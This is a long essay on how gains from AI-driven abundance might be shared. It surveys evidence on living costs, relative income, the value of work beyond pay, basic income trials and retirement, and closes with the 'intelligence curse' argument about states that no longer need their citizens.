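A household that already spent half its income on rent does worse, and one that owns its home does much better. The table shows how much each of the three households can buy after paying for housing, measured in the old prices, if all get the same pay rise and both rents go up by 60 percent.

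| Fall in the price of other goods | Rent was 40 (60 left before) | Rent was 50 (50 left before) | Owns home outright (100 left before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 40 | 120 |
| 5 percent | 58.9 | 42.1 | 126.3 |
| 10 percent | 62.2 | 44.4 | 133.3 |
| 20 percent | 70 | 50 | 150 |

Whether growing abundance feels like scarcity depends on which prices fall and who was already buying those things. AI should reduce the price of legal advice, design and software most, but a family that spends half its income on rent probably doesn't buy much of them. It would gain more from cheaper food, energy and medicine.

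Official inflation figures may not show this. For the household that paid 40 in rent, two fifths of its budget rose in price by 60 percent and the rest fell by 10 percent, so its prices rose by 18 percent overall and its real income by less than 2 percent. But statisticians calculate inflation from an average budget. If the average household spends a quarter of its income on rent, they will report inflation of 7.5 percent, and anyone who applies that figure to this household will conclude that it is almost 12 percent better off.

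The figures can also understate how much people's lives have improved. If a family that could never have afforded a lawyer starts getting good free legal advice from an AI system, its life improves but its spending doesn't change. Price indexes capture new products of this kind poorly. Someone who cites inflation statistics to show that renters are fine, or that they are being ruined, should first look at what those renters buy.

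### Linen shirts and leather shoes

People have always needed housing, but other needs are new and arise because of what other people own. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith distinguished necessaries, which he thought governments should avoid taxing, from luxuries. He counted as necessary whatever custom made it indecent for respectable people, "even of the lowest order", to be without. That included the labourer's linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen.

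Custom required leather shoes for both men and women in England, but only for men in Scotland. It required them for neither in France, where poor people could wear wooden shoes or go barefoot without embarrassment. Smith explained that a labourer needed a shirt to avoid being misjudged. People would take the lack of one as a sign of a degree of poverty that they assumed nobody fell into "without extreme bad conduct".

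Adam Smith thought wages would adjust to the price of necessities, since labourers must be able to afford them. But he said wages also depend on the demand for labour. If AI reduces that demand, rising living costs may not lead to higher pay.

Two centuries later, economists and sociologists argued about whether poverty in rich countries was absolute or relative. In 1936, 31 percent of working-class people in the English city of York were poor by a standard based mainly on nutrition and other physical needs. By 1951, less than 3 percent were poor by the same standard. Critics such as the sociologist Peter Townsend thought the standard was out of date. Using a higher poverty line, Townsend found that one in seven Britons was poor in 1960.

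Amartya Sen's *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Sen distinguishes having a thing from being able to do something with it. A bicycle is a commodity, and the ability to get around is what he calls a capability. He thinks a person's standard of living consists of their capabilities. Owning a bicycle doesn't help someone who can't ride it get around, and happiness is a poor measure of living standards because a cheerful person may be content without being able to go anywhere.

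He then argues that poverty is "an absolute notion in the space of capabilities" but often a relative one in terms of commodities. The labourer needs to appear in public without shame, and either he can or he can't. What he needs for this depends on what everyone else is wearing. Sen gives three modern examples:

- A British or Irish child may need a television to follow the school programme, while a child in Tanzania does not. Both have the same need, which is to be educated, but the British child must own more to meet it.
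- Where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, so a family without a car may be unable to make journeys that it could have made in a poorer society.
- Where most people have refrigerators and freezers, shops may change how they sell food, and it becomes harder to manage without one.

Each case supports the conclusion that people can own more yet be able to do less, and none depends on envy. Sen distinguishes achieving less than other people from achieving absolutely less because one has fallen behind them. The carless family has the second problem. Even if it doesn't care what its neighbours drive, it still can't get to work.

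Sen does not think that poverty is entirely relative. He says it would be absurd to call someone poor for being able to buy only one Cadillac a day when others could buy two. He also criticises measures that treat poverty purely as inequality. Such a measure could have missed the starvation in the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45 because so many people were starving. Sen's view therefore supports the objection that absolute living standards matter most, provided that those standards include what people can do as well as what they own.

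A harder problem for Sen is deciding which capabilities count. Peacock argues that Sen's approach logically allows for "affluent poor" people, who have plenty of money but live in a community where taking part costs even more. Many readers wouldn't call someone poor for being unable to keep up with a circle of millionaires. *On the subject of linen shirts*, from the free-market Adam Smith Institute, responds to a campaign that calls household appliances essentials by pointing out that washing machines have been common for less than a century. One can reasonably see a growing list of necessities as a sign that life has improved.

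The best reply is to keep the list of capabilities short. Learning, getting to work, seeing a doctor and dealing with officials are things nearly everyone has to do. Washing machines make life easier, so their spread is progress. But if the last launderette then closes and a family without a machine can't wash its clothes, that family has lost something, and other people's gains don't make up for it.

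### When people cannot manage without AI

AI systems could become necessities, as the car did. Suppose a benefits office runs a telephone line that costs $1 million a year and receives 200,000 calls, or $5 a call. The office introduces an AI assistant, and nine callers in ten choose it instead. If the line still costs as much to run, the remaining 20,000 calls cost $50 each, and a manager with a tight budget will want to close it. If the line closes, most claimants get faster help than before, but people who have no smartphone, or whose language the assistant handles badly, can no longer claim.

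At work, the standard is what an employer expects someone to finish in a day. If most accountants use AI to prepare twice as many tax returns, an accountant who works as well as ever without it will look slow. As with Smith's labourer, other people may mistake a lack of equipment or training for laziness. At school, teachers may set projects that assume every pupil has an AI tutor at home, as British schools once assumed every pupil had a television.

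These cases are analogies, and how common similar cases become with AI will depend on how employers and governments use it. Needing AI may also be less of a burden than needing a car, because cars are expensive, while the price of basic AI has been falling fast and several companies give it away. People would still need a device, a connection and the skill to use them, but a government could provide these for far less than it would cost to buy everyone a car.

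Cheap access to AI helps people less when they use it to compete with each other. If 100 equally good applicants compete for ten jobs, each has a 10 percent chance. Suppose half of them start using AI to improve their applications, and this makes each of them twice as likely to be chosen as someone who doesn't. Their chances rise to about 13 percent, and the other applicants' chances fall to about 7 percent. Once everyone uses AI, they are all back at 10 percent, but anyone who stops using it will fall behind. If a better system comes out for $200 a month, the same process would start again.

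Hirsch observed that when everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, no one sees better. The same applies to any use of AI whose main purpose is to beat someone else. Using AI to understand an illness is different, because one person's gain doesn't cancel another's. Many uses are mixed. A job application written with AI competes with other applications, but it might also help the employer find a better match.

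### Do people mind having less than their neighbours?

The losses described so far are practical. Researchers have also studied whether other people's good fortune in itself makes us less happy.

The economist Erzo Luttmer's 2005 article "Neighbors as Negatives" used an American survey that interviewed the same people in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, and compared their answers with average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more were less happy. A rise in the neighbours' earnings reduced a person's happiness about as much as an equal fall in their own.

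Places with high earnings also tend to be expensive, so some of the effect may come from rent. If so, it is evidence for the household example above and not for envy. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) separates four ways in which other people's income could affect us: better public services, higher living costs, expectations about our own future, and direct feelings about the comparison. In its estimates, based on Gallup surveys, wellbeing is higher when median income is higher in a person's postal district, but lower when median income is higher in the surrounding metropolitan area. This pattern is hard to explain by envy alone, which ought to be strongest toward close neighbors.

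*Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) avoids much of this difficulty by using an experiment. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the pay of California's public employees online. The researchers emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the website, then surveyed all staff a few days later. Nearly half of those who received the email had used the site, compared with about a fifth of the others, and most new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

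Among 6,411 respondents, people paid less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied with their work and pay, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of them who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about 20 percent. People paid above the median did not become more satisfied. Nearly all of the effect was among the lowest-paid quarter, and a person's pay rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

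These effects are averages over everyone who received the email, including many who never visited the website, so the effect on those who did is probably larger. Only about a fifth of staff answered the survey, and the email lowered the response rate slightly. To check for bias, the researchers sent some staff a similar email about a website that listed only top administrators' pay, and it lowered the response rate by a similar amount. A bigger uncertainty is what people were reacting to. They may have disliked earning less than others, or they may have concluded that their employer was treating them unfairly. Card and colleagues mention research that found no loss of happiness among people whose neighbours won the lottery, and a lottery win doesn't reflect on anyone else's work.

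Norway's tax records became easy to search online in 2001, so people could look up what their neighbours earned. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29 percent after the change, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. Perez-Truglia thinks some of this, though probably not all, came from people revising their idea of where their income ranked.

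Nobody in either study became poorer, because publishing pay in California and incomes in Norway changed only what people knew. If unhappiness of this kind were the whole problem, hiding the information would solve it more cheaply than sharing the income. Norway moved in that direction in 2014 by letting people see who had searched for their records, as the American Economic Association explains.

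This is why there is some force to the objection that envy doesn't entitle anyone to anything. Few people think they are owed compensation for a neighbour's new kitchen, even if it makes them miserable. The carless family and the renter have a better case, because they can no longer do something they need to do. The research on feelings matters more for politics, because it suggests that many people could be discontented in an AI boom even as their own incomes rose.

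### Has growth made whole countries happier?

If people cared only about their relative income, growth that raised everyone's income equally would make nobody happier. The economist Richard Easterlin made a similar claim in 1974. Richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, and richer countries are on average happier than poorer ones, but he found that a country does not become happier as it grows richer over the long run. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox.

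Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008. They found that wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income at much the same rate within countries as between them. This is a problem for the relative-income explanation. If wellbeing depended mostly on comparison with fellow citizens, the same proportional difference in income should go with a much larger difference in wellbeing within a country than between countries. Stevenson and Wolfers also found that happiness rose over time with economic growth, although the United States was an exception. In Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox, Again*, Wolfers says that Easterlin tried to refute these findings and failed.

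Easterlin replied that his critics were confusing short-term changes with long-term ones. People become less happy in a recession and recover afterwards. If a country's first survey comes in a slump and its last in a boom, income and happiness will seem to rise together, even if happiness has no long-term upward trend. After removing the effects of the business cycle, he found no significant positive relationship between long-term growth and happiness across countries worldwide.

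The dispute over the Easterlin paradox has continued for half a century since Easterlin's first article on it. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, describes it as still controversial and often misunderstood, partly because people treat comparisons between countries at one time as evidence about changes within a country over decades. The survey evidence is also limited because people rate their lives on a fixed scale, and someone whose expectations have risen may give the same score to a much better life.

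Neither result would settle whether AI-driven abundance is worth having. If Easterlin is right, a country is still better off when fewer of its children die, even if surveys show its people are no happier. If Stevenson and Wolfers are right, growth usually makes people happier on average, but we can learn little from that average about people whose rent has gone up faster than their pay.

### Who would buy the output?

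Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that abundance itself could fail if income isn't shared. An economy has to match production with demand, he says, and demand requires "broadly distributed purchasing power". If companies replace workers with AI on a large scale, he asks, who will their customers be? He cites Henry Ford, who is said to have paid high wages so that ordinary people could afford cars.

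The money that companies save on wages becomes profit or lower prices for buyers, so the simplest version of this argument, in which that money disappears, is wrong. The effect on demand depends on whether the people who receive the money spend it.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of falling labour share, that AI raises output from 100 to 150 while workers' income stays at 60 and owners' income rises from 40 to 90. Workers spend 95 percent of their income and owners spend 40 percent. Before the boom, households buy 73 units of output, and someone has to buy the other 27 for other purposes, such as building factories. Afterwards households buy 93, which leaves 57. Companies can sell everything if they want to invest that much in data centres and power stations, but otherwise they will cut production and output will never reach 150. Moving 20 from owners to workers would reduce the 57 left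 over to 46.

The weak demand O'Reilly warns about is a real risk, particularly if incomes shift quickly and investment then slows. But governments can respond with lower interest rates and public spending. An economy could also keep its factories busy making yachts, rockets and castles for a small number of very rich people, while most people still had very little. The case against such an economy is based on welfare and justice, and doesn't depend on a shortage of customers.

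The Ford story shows why companies won't solve the problem alone. If Ford paid a worker an extra dollar and the worker spent ten cents of it on Ford cars, the company would get back only its profit on those ten cents. Each employer gains when others pay well but loses money by doing it alone. Ford had other reasons to raise wages, such as the cost of constantly replacing workers who quit.

O'Reilly is more persuasive about the supply side. He points out that a discovery has to pass through testing, regulation, manufacturing and distribution before it helps anyone, and that whoever controls one of those stages can hold up the rest. He imagines AI making a cancer vaccine cheap to discover, but drug companies charging a fortune for it to make up for lost sales of the older drugs it replaces. The companies could charge that much because of a patent, not because of the lost sales, and patients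 who couldn't pay would go without a vaccine that costs very little to make.

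## Is an income enough if people have no part in producing it?

Suppose the nurse who lost her job to the free AI clinic received $60,000 a year for life, which was the average pay of the clinic's staff. Her income would be the same as before and her days would be free. Whether she had lost anything would then depend on what the job gave her besides money. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites an American poll in which 67 percent of people said that jobs are necessary for purpose and dignity.

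The evidence on this question comes from people who lost their jobs, received money they had not earned, or retired, because no country has paid its whole population not to work.

### What a job supplies besides pay

The only large employer in Marienthal, a village near Vienna, was a textile factory that shut during the Great Depression. A research team that included the social psychologist Marie Jahoda went there in the early 1930s to see how people lived without work. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. One woman told the team that she longed to go back to the factory, both for the wages and because, shut up at home by herself, "one isn't really alive" (quoted in Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*).

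Jahoda later developed a theory from this work, which Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, set out and test. Earning a living is what she called the manifest function of a job, the one everybody has in mind. A job also has five latent functions, which nobody designed it to have:

- Time structure. A job divides up the day and the week for people who have followed timetables since childhood and often can't organise their time alone.
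- Social contact. Workers regularly meet people outside their family.
- Collective purpose. They contribute to something larger than themselves and feel useful to others.
- Status. Almost any job earns more respect than unemployment does.
- Activity. Other people set goals that get workers moving.

Jahoda thought that employment meets deep-seated needs, such as those for social contact and a structured day, and that hobbies and voluntary work can meet them only in part. The psychologist David Fryer blamed unemployed people's distress mainly on poverty, which takes away their control over their lives and stops them from planning ahead. Jahoda's study of the Austrian village of Marienthal can't settle the disagreement, because the villagers lost their work and their pay together.

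Paul and colleagues combined the results of many earlier studies and found that each of the five functions predicted mental health after they controlled for money and the other four. Money also predicted mental health after they controlled for the five functions. Together the six explained 19 percent of the variation in mental health between people. These are correlations, and poor mental health probably accounts for part of them, since a depressed person may struggle to keep to a timetable or see friends.

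Both Jahoda and Fryer seem to have been partly right. In an Australian study that Chan and colleagues describe, financial strain was the strongest predictor of unemployed people's wellbeing, but status, time structure and purpose also mattered. Social contact did not matter, and European surveys show that unemployed people don't necessarily see less of their friends. Loneliness may still be part of the problem, and Friehe and Pfeifer (2025), who used a long-running German survey, think that policies to reduce it could help the unemployed.

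### How large is the loss?

*The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 studies that followed people over time in rich countries. Unemployed people's wellbeing was on average 0.32 standard deviations below that of people with jobs. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, the average unemployed person has lower wellbeing than about 63 percent of people with jobs. Among people out of work for more than a year or two, the gap was 0.76 standard deviations, or 0.53 without two less reliable estimates.

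Some of the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people existed before the unemployed lost their jobs. Gedikli and colleagues found that low wellbeing predicts later unemployment more strongly than unemployment predicts later low wellbeing. In the few studies that measured how people's wellbeing changed when they became unemployed, it fell by an average of 0.25.

The averages also are not adjusted for income, so they include the harm from losing a wage. Gedikli and colleagues say that wellbeing still falls in studies that do adjust for income. The advice in What Works Wellbeing's *Unemployment, (Re)employment and Wellbeing*, a British evidence summary, rests on the same finding. But neither gives an average for the part of the fall unrelated to money.

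Job loss can also be dangerous. Chan and colleagues report that among Danish workers whose workplaces closed, the death rate was 79 percent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 percent higher 20 years later, although Denmark has a generous welfare system. Some research, however, has found that unemployed people's day-to-day mood is about as good as everyone else's, because they spend fewer hours on work they dislike. But they are much less satisfied with their lives as a whole.

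### Work against cash in a refugee camp

Hussam and colleagues used an experiment with Rohingya refugees to separate the value of work from the value of pay. In late 2017 about 780,000 Rohingya fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and settled in camps in southern Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs. Only 11 percent of participants had worked in the month before the experiment, and many spent hours a day napping or sitting idle.

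The researchers recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45 and randomly assigned the blocks where they lived to three groups for eight weeks.

| Group | People | Average weekly payment | What they did | Change in wellbeing index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 165 | 50 taka ($0.60) | Short weekly survey | Baseline |
| Cash | 165 | 450 taka ($5.30) | Short weekly survey | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
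| Work | 415 | 450 taka ($5.30) | Survey, plus three days' work | +0.21 |

Each working day, people in the work group walked around their block four times and marked on picture sheets what 15 of their neighbours were doing. The four walks took about two and a half hours in total. Aid organisations were to use the results to plan their services. The index covers depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, stability and a sense of control.

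The work and cash groups received the same money, so the difference of 0.15 between them is the effect of the work apart from the pay. Cash raised life satisfaction but did little for the rest of the index. Work reduced depression severity by 0.24 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that a separate team achieved with a year of counselling for Rohingya mothers. People in the work group also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are hard to fake to please a researcher.

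At the end, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week of work, at wages ranging down to zero. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing (the paper's abstract gives 66 percent). Of all the workers, 55 percent chose unpaid work over receiving 200 taka, as much as the average refugee's savings, for answering a short survey. Nearly everyone who asked for the extra week then did the work.

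The reasons for the effect are less clear. The biggest change was in how people ranked their own value to their families. Men ranked themselves higher when they had work and lower when they only had cash, while women ranked themselves higher either way. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that social contact or a fixed schedule was responsible. They gave some workers a calendar of their working days and told the others their days only week by week, and the calendar made no difference. These findings fit Jahoda's view that work gives people status better than her view that it structures their time.

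The result may not apply far beyond the camp. Refugees who had lost their homes and could not legally get jobs probably valued a few hours of light, useful work more than most people would. A clerk in a rich country, for example, has many more ways to fill a day. Eight weeks is also too short for boredom to set in.

### Money for people who can still work

The refugees who received only cash had little chance of finding a job. In most other studies of cash without work, people could take a job. These studies differ greatly in how much people received.

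| Recipients | Payment | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income adults in Illinois and Texas | $1,000 a month | Three years, from 2020 |
| Villagers in rural Kenya | About $22.50 a month per adult | Twelve years, from 2018 |
| Residents of Alaska | A yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 | Every year since 1982 |
| Eastern Cherokee adults in North Carolina | About $4,000 a year at first | Since 1996, with no end date |
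| Lottery winners in Sweden and the United States | Averages from under $400,000 to $7.2 million | Usually one win |

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 such trials in the United States between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients. Cities and charities ran many of them. OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran a trial in Illinois and Texas that has unusually detailed data on work. It compared 1,000 people who received $1,000 a month with 2,000 who received $50. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 percent.

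*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and that their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Households earned 28 cents less for every dollar they received. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and they did not find better jobs or get significantly more education.

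Recipients were happier in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that stress and mental health in the same trial also improved at first, but that these gains had gone by the second year. Physical health did not improve over the three years. The January 2026 revisions of both papers keep these conclusions. Inflation may explain a little of why the gains faded. American prices rose by about 18 percent during the trial, so the last payments bought about 15 percent less than the first. The trial also began during the pandemic, when a reliable cheque may have mattered more than usual. In 2025 OpenResearch reported a different kind of gain, that parents on the larger payment spent more on their children and supervised them more closely.

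Results from other American trials differ on how long the benefits last. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) reports that, in a trial among Black women in Georgia, recipients were still sleeping better and feeling less distress than the comparison group after two years. But the abstract in Family Perspective's *In Research Digest* (2026) describes a trial, published in 2025, that found no improvement in the mental health of low-income mothers who received about $15,000 over four years, which raised their incomes by only 18 percent.

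In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in some villages and has promised to do so for 12 years. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and colleagues reported in 2023 that people there worked about as much overall as people in other villages, but moved from wage jobs into businesses of their own. Early in the pandemic, recipients were also slightly less likely to be hungry, ill or depressed. A review of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries found that, on average, they raised both the amount people worked and their psychological wellbeing (abstract reproduced in Knight 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*). Cash in these places can be a way into work, because a villager can use it to buy stock for a shop.

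Alaska's dividend comes from a state fund built with oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend did not change overall employment but increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Wankyo Chung and colleagues found small benefits for birth weight. The dividend is too small to live on, so few Alaskans could stop working because of it, and its size probably also limits what we can learn from it about satisfaction.

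The Eastern Cherokee tribe opened a casino in the 1990s and has shared the profits among its members since. Randall Akee and colleagues found in 2010 that parents worked as much as before, and that children in the poorest families got about an extra year of education. Jane Costello and colleagues, who were already studying children's mental health in the area, found that behavioural problems fell by about 40 percent among children whose families the payments lifted out of poverty, though anxiety and depression did not change. Closer supervision by parents seemed to explain much of the improvement, and OpenResearch found something similar.

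Lottery winners come closest to having enough money never to work again. Chan and colleagues report that 85 to 89 percent of them kept working. In the American study with the largest prizes, the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Swedish winners typically took a few weeks of unpaid leave or worked shorter hours. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in 2020 that Swedes who had won large sums were more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though their mental health had improved much less. Vivalt and colleagues caution that lottery players tend to be richer and more willing to take risks than the people a public scheme would help.

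These studies are good evidence that most people would keep working if they had a secure income. They are much weaker evidence about life with an income and no work available, because almost everyone in them could still find work, and most did. Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would fall well short of what people need, but they left basic income trials out of their review because the participants were not out of work. The refugees' experience supports that conclusion more directly, although cash didn't make the refugees worse off overall.

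### Why are so many retired people content?

Retirement suggests that people can have a good life without a job. In the large American surveys that Chan and colleagues review, over 90 percent of retired people are satisfied with their lives. Yet Paul and colleagues found that retired people lack Jahoda's five functions of employment almost as much as unemployed people do, though they are less short of money. In one study, about 70 percent of people went through retirement with little change in wellbeing, 25 percent had a dip and recovered, and 5 percent steadily improved. The researchers found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, but they included only people who survived at least about eight years into retirement.

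Choice explains part of the difference. Between 20 and 30 percent of retired people say they had to stop working, for example because of illness or a layoff, and their wellbeing suffers much as it does in unemployment. Having the role they want matters for mothers too. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than any other group, including mothers who worked only because they needed the money and would rather have been at home.

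Other people's expectations matter as well. Chan and colleagues describe Germans who were unemployed until they reached retirement age. When they became pensioners, they grew considerably more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23 percent when people passed the early retirement age. All that changed for these people was that they were no longer expected to have a job. They gained no activity, contact or money.

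This is encouraging because it means people can live well without work when society accepts it. But retired people have usually spent decades working, and many see their pension as something they earned. A 25-year-old whom AI has replaced would have no such history and usually no choice about leaving work. Retirement also seems to speed up the decline of memory and other mental abilities, which would matter more for someone with 60 years ahead of them.

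### Care, voluntary work and jobs from the state

Paid jobs are not the only way to be useful. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier and more satisfied, and Chan and colleagues report benefits from as little as an hour or two a week. Healthy, cheerful people are also more likely to volunteer, so volunteering may explain less of the difference than it seems to. But if even part of the effect is real, a purposeful role could take much less time than a full-time job. The refugees worked only about seven and a half hours a week.

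Care for other people is more demanding. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, while those who are the main carers for their grandchildren are often under strain. Paul and colleagues found no significant difference between homemakers and employed people on Jahoda's five functions. This may mean that running a home supplies those functions, or that there were too few studies to detect a difference. Parents and carers would still have a role in an economy where AI did most of the paid work, and it would be odd to say they produced nothing, although GDP leaves out their unpaid work.

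Governments can also create jobs. Most Gulf states employed over 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector in 2001, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones. Public jobs there are also safer, better paid and less demanding, so pay may explain more of the difference in happiness than the role does. Better evidence comes from the Civilian Conservation Corps, which hired young American men for conservation work during the Great Depression. Chan and colleagues report that participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lifetimes.

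A created job would probably do less good if everyone knew an AI system could do it better for free. The refugees, by contrast, believed their counts would help aid organisations. Some work is valuable because a person does it, as when a volunteer visits someone who is lonely, and these roles are more likely to last.

### What if nobody expected anyone to work?

Nearly all of this research comes from societies where adults are expected to have jobs. If AI did most of the work, that expectation might fade, and much of the shame of unemployment might fade too. In a British study, unemployment hurt people less when their partner, other adults in their household or people of the same sex in their region were also out of work. Gedikli and colleagues compared countries to test this idea, but they found a clear difference between countries with strong and weak work norms only after removing one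 very large study.

Marienthal and the refugee camp both count against the idea that shame explains all the harm of joblessness. Most people in Marienthal lost their work at once, and they were still miserable. In the camp almost nobody had a regular job, so being without one was normal, and work still improved people's wellbeing. But both places were desperately poor, and the men in them had grown up expecting to support their families. People raised in a rich society without that expectation might feel differently.

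The transition is likely to be harder than what comes after it. If AI replaces a third of workers and the rest keep their jobs, people will probably still judge one another by their work, so those who have lost theirs will suffer both the loss and the stigma.

### From plenty to flourishing

Brink Lindsey, who wrote the Niskanen Center essay on abundance, distinguishes mass plenty from mass flourishing in his 2026 book, *The Permanent Problem*. In mass plenty, most people have what they need materially. The title comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted that once humanity had solved scarcity, its permanent problem would be how to "live wisely and agreeably and well". Flourishing means solving that problem too. Lindsey thinks rich countries have largely reached plenty but not flourishing.

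Lindsey doesn't expect better jobs to close the gap, because he thinks most people do work they would never choose for its own sake. He wants housing, energy, transport and health care to become so cheap that a person could pay for a comfortable retirement by working a fraction of today's hours. Many people would then retire in their thirties or forties, and others would work part-time or run small businesses from home. He calls this "graduating" from paid work, as opposed to being pushed out by machines.

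The research on retirement supports that contrast, because Lindsey's early retirees would choose when to stop and would live on their own savings. It also suggests that the same technology could affect people very differently depending on who decides when they stop working. A worker who saves enough to leave at 40 and a colleague whose employer replaces her at 40 might have the same income and free time, but only the first would resemble the contented pensioners.

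Free time alone does not make people flourish, as the unread library books in Marienthal show. Lindsey shares this worry. He thinks phones and AI chatbots are already absorbing people's attention in ways that make their lives worse, and he hopes for social movements that would help people live differently. It is unclear how such movements would reach people who did not choose to stop working.

### Compensation that is not money

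In Yicai's *分配成为决定AI社会走向的关键* (roughly, "Distribution will decide where AI society goes", 2026), a group at the Pangoal Institution, a Beijing think tank, imagines a society in which most people do little or no productive labour, and not by choice. The group proposes free basic services, a cash dividend and shared ownership of AI assets, but argues that even if the money were adequate, people would still suffer some losses of identity, dignity, belonging and the right to be heard.

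The group suggests three kinds of compensation for these losses. A government could recognise what people in disappearing occupations contributed by giving them formal honours and paying for them to pass on their skills. It could give people whose lives AI is changing a say in the decisions that affect them. In regions that lose their industries, it could invest in public spaces and mutual-aid networks. The group also wants society to treat art, lifelong learning, community work and family care as respected contributions.

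Yicai's article offers no evidence that any of this would work, but other research bears on it. The Germans who felt better on becoming pensioners show that a change of status can help even when nothing else changes. But an award alone may do little. Hussam and colleagues gave half of the people in their experiment a certificate for taking part, and it did not add to the benefit of working. They designed the certificate to help people find jobs rather than to honour them, so this is only indirect evidence. Respect for a former call-centre worker also depends on neighbours and relatives, whose opinions a government can't simply dictate.

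There is more evidence for giving people a say in decisions, since people who choose to leave work do much better than people who are forced to. But they would need that say early enough to affect the choice. An insurance clerk who can help to decide how quickly her employer automates her department, or whether she moves to another job or retires, has some of the control that contented pensioners had. Being consulted only about the design of a community centre, after she has lost her job, would not give her that control.

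## Would people keep their share if they had no power over its source?

The nurse with $60,000 a year for life depends on somebody to keep paying it. Several writers on AI think this dependence is the weak point of any plan to share abundance by sending people money. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people largely because they need them, so payments to people nobody needs will last only as long as the payer's goodwill.

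### Why governments and employers need people

Drago and Laine (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They think that states, companies and large bureaucracies care about a person either because the person brings in money, through taxes or profits, or because the person can affect whether those in charge stay in charge, by voting or threatening revolt. A government funded by its citizens' taxes gains from good schools and fair courts, because educated people with secure property earn more. A technology company provides free meals and laundry because its engineers could otherwise leave for a rival.

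Both examples depend on leverage, meaning the power to make someone worse off by withholding something they need. If AI does the work for less than a person costs, a strike does little harm and a better school brings in no extra tax. Drago and Laine argue that governments would then lose a financial reason to pay for schools, even if parents always want human teachers, as a common reply holds. They think competition makes this worse, since a country that taxes its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind one that does not.

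*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond money. States also depend on people to staff their security forces and legal systems. A president who wants to break up a lawful protest today needs willing officers, and some may refuse where automated police might not.

### What oil did to different countries

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its citizens' work. Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They expect income from AI to affect governments much as income from oil has.

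The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each kept the same autocratic ruler from then on. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept control of the oil money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 per thousand to 109.

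Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, Omanis received a share because they could endanger the sultan, although he did not need their taxes. This supports the idea that leverage matters, but also means it need not come from work. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone once governments had advanced AI. A regime could return to repression at any time, and surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make an uprising hopeless.

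People hopeful about AI usually point to Norway, whose oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident. But the economist Steinar Holden points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption and a critical press, long before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

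Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supply 11.5 percent of it in the average rich country, and they argue that a shift towards the pattern of an oil state would show that the curse was taking hold. But their own figures suggest this is a poor warning sign. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet living conditions in the two countries are very different.

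Other specialists doubt that there is a general resource curse. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that oil may harm democracy only in certain places or periods, such as after the price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

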